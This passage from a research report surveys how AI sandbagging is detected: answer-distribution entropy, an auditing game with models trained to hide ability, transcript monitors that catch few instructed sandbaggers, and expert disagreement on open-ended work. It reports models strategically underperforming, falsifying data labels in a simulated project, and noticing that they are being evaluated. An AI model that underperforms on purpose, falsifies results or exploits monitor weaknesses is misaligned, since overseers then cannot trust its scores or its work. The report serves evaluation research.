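An evaluator can use normalised entropy to measure how evenly a model's answers are spread across the letters. It is 1 when the spread is even and 0 when every answer is the same letter. Llama's fell from 0.97 to 0.68. The calculation takes little compute and needs only the model's answers.

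However, only one of the three models showed the pattern. The study's planned main test was also inconclusive, because Llama kept the same letter after rotation on 37% of questions, short of the 50% standard Cacioli had set. Nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would cause a similar shift in an honest model. Cacioli also expects the method to work less well on more sophisticated models, which may not use such a crude shortcut.

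### An auditing game

Researchers can also train a model to underperform without telling the people who test it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of this kind, organised by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform on some tests. The team could restore both models' full performance to confirm that they still had the ability. The other three models were not trained to underperform, though two had harmless quirks, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer.

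A second team had to find the sandbaggers, given the models, their test results and a weaker model that it knew to be honest. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it recommended only Cedar for release. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because under the rules a sandbagger counted as caught only if the team was at least 90% confident.

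Some of the false alarms came from wrong expectations. One honest model was a copy of the weaker reference model, altered to appear larger, so the team expected more of it and found its ordinary failures suspicious. Another honest model got 49.9% on a set of science questions. An AI tool that compared transcripts treated this as a possible sign of deliberate calibration because it was so close to 50%.

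In another 80 hours, the team could also train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct worked example from a test, then checked how much the model's score on that test rose. The table compares this method with the main earlier ones. A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, in this case to detect signs of dishonesty.

| Method | Result for the sandbaggers | Result for honest models |
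|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar, raised some suspicion of Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Raised Oak's score by 8 points, had little effect on Cedar | Often raised scores by as much or more |
| Probes | Pointed to Cedar, failed on Oak | False alarms, partly caused by quirks |
| Training on one correct example | Restored full performance in both | Sometimes raised scores by about 10 points |

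Training showed that Cedar was performing below its ability and that one other model was honest, which brought the team to two correct answers out of five. The team ran out of time to try training on the hacking test where Oak held back. A later analysis found that training would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 points, although Oak had been scoring only 13 points below its ability. The improvement after training can therefore greatly overstate the original shortfall.

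After the game, the researchers also added random noise to the models' internal settings. Noise usually makes a model worse, but it can disrupt whatever makes the model hold back. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% of their starting value on tasks where models sandbagged and 4% where they didn't. The difference was too inconsistent to identify sandbaggers reliably.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer that only wants an accurate score can train every model on a correct example without knowing which ones were sandbagging. The developer still won't know which models it can trust on other work.

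The study had only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of detectives, so it can't provide reliable error rates. In the practice round, which used simpler models, the detectives caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged no honest model. Cedar and Oak were both versions of the same Llama model. Training had built the underperformance directly into them, so they may have been easier to restore than a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. But a model that has to reason about when to sandbag might reveal the sandbagging in its reasoning.

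The game also tested only fairly large shortfalls. A model counted as a sandbagger if it could do at least 10 points better on some test, while the rules let honest models score up to 5 points lower than the models they came from. A deliberate shortfall of 2 points would have been within that allowance.

### Underperformance that nobody requested

There are far fewer reports of models that sandbagged without being told or trained to. Cacioli cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which some leading models strategically underperformed as part of wider scheming. According to Taylor and colleagues, such scheming occurred in specially crafted scenarios. The study is therefore evidence of what models may do when they have a reason to sandbag, but not of how often they sandbag in ordinary tests.

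Developers now look for sandbagging in their own test transcripts. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, describes how the company checked Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts and rated each from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging in the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

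Outside evaluators have mostly looked for sabotage, which includes deliberately bad work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. The UK AI Security Institute also found none when it later ran similar tests on Astra.

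Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, did find deliberate bad work. In a simulated research project on AI welfare, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, according to OpenAI. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. Falsifying data differs from scoring low on a test, but it misleads people who rely on the work in much the same way. Apollo does not consider Astra's low rate strong evidence of good behaviour, because the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated. It did so in 41% and 51% of samples at the two reasoning settings reported.

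Finding no sandbagging is more reassuring if the monitor would have caught most of it. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on software tasks and avoid detection, the first stage of its regular monitoring system flagged only 2.1% of cases. At that rate, a monitor would have about a 50% chance of flagging none of 30 sandbagged tasks. Anthropic's monitoring may be better, and a model that isn't trying to hide would be easier to catch. But a report of no cases is weak evidence unless the same monitor has been tested on known cases.

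### Work without a right answer

Most of these tests have clear right answers, but research and advice usually don't. Suppose someone asks a model for the main risks of a business plan, and the model lists five of the six it could have identified. Competent advisers might disagree about whether the sixth was worth mentioning, so its absence isn't obviously a mistake.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much experts disagree about proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a Claude model, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. Each researcher's scores implied which of two proposals on the same question they preferred. These preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

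The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. After the discussions, agreement with researchers from outside the pair was 68% when the scorer reported strong confidence. The final benchmark also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale. It contains 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

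Disagreement on this scale makes a shortfall much harder to detect. Suppose a model's proposals are normally better than a set of reference proposals in half of comparisons, but the model holds back so that only 40% are better. With a perfect judge, an overseer needs about 210 comparisons to detect the drop. If judges are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 68% agreement means that each is right about 80% of the time, and the overseer needs about 600 comparisons. With 53% agreement, each judge is right about 62% of the time, and the overseer needs about 3,600. These estimates hold only if one proposal really is better, which may not be true when experts disagree about what matters.

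Using only confident judgments improves agreement but leaves out most comparisons. In the analysis by Baig and colleagues, strong-confidence judgments made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. A check limited to these judgments would miss a model that performed below its ability only on contested questions.

AI judges did worse than the experts. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark 60% of the time, and the others' results were indistinguishable from chance given the small sample. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates of which was better by up to 25 percentage points.

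Training on a correct example, the method that worked best in the auditing game, is also hard to use here. Taylor and colleagues note that nobody may be able to produce such an example for open-ended research. Developers could train on tasks with known answers and hope that the improvement carries over to other tasks. This worked for Cedar, which held back on many tests, but not for Oak, which held back on one.

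An overseer could also use the random checks described earlier, since they don't require a known honest level. Judges would compare the answers without knowing which ones the model expected someone to check.

### What else can explain a low score

When a model scores lower than expected, evaluators can test possible explanations by changing one condition at a time. The easiest to test is usually weak elicitation, meaning that the test didn't bring out what the model can do. If that is the cause, better tools, more time or a clearer prompt should raise the score. In two cases, the test conditions could explain the difference without the model holding back. Software accounted for the 37-point difference in Astra's results, and Fable 5's agreement with the experts rose from 48% to 60% when it used its highest reasoning setting instead of a low one.

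Refusals can also lower a score substantially. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge about biological threats, Astra scored 63%, compared with 80% for experts. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, Astra's score rose to 90%. These scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 errors. The 63% score probably understates Astra's knowledge, but the 90% score is accurate only if Astra could have correctly answered every question it refused or left incomplete.

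Open refusals are easy to recognise if evaluators keep them separate from wrong answers. Souly and colleagues reported that two of their four models often refused to help with the research tasks, but they did not count these refusals as sabotage. Some refusals come from software around the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable 5 never received prompts that Anthropic's safeguards had flagged. In some tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, so a low score could partly reflect the older model's answers. Evaluators had to search separate logs to find out whether this had happened.

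Laziness learned in training, like the code reviewer's habit of skipping tests, is harder to identify because the model gives an ordinary answer that is worse than it could be. Taylor and colleagues warn that training meant to remove dangerous abilities can similarly just hide them, so that a model underperforms without planning to. More training on the task should raise the model's score in these cases, but it would also raise a strategic sandbagger's score, and sometimes an honest model's.

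The clearest difference between laziness and strategy is whether the consequences of the score affect the model's performance. An evaluator could give a model the same questions several times and vary only what the prompt says a high score will lead to. A lazy model should do about equally badly each time, while a strategic one should do worse when a high score would lead to restrictions. *Propensities Please* takes a related approach, testing whether a model would sandbag if it believed oversight was effective, instead of trying to prove that it sandbagged on a particular test.

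A difference in performance between the prompts would be good evidence that the model responds to the stakes, though it might be acting out the scenario it was given. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because Astra often recognises evaluations, and a model that recognised the comparison as a test could perform equally well, or equally badly, under every prompt.

Weak elicitation and refusal are the first explanations to check, since both have greatly lowered the scores of recent models. There is much less evidence of spontaneous strategic sandbagging on ordinary tests. It may be rare, or current methods may miss many cases, especially if the shortfall is small.
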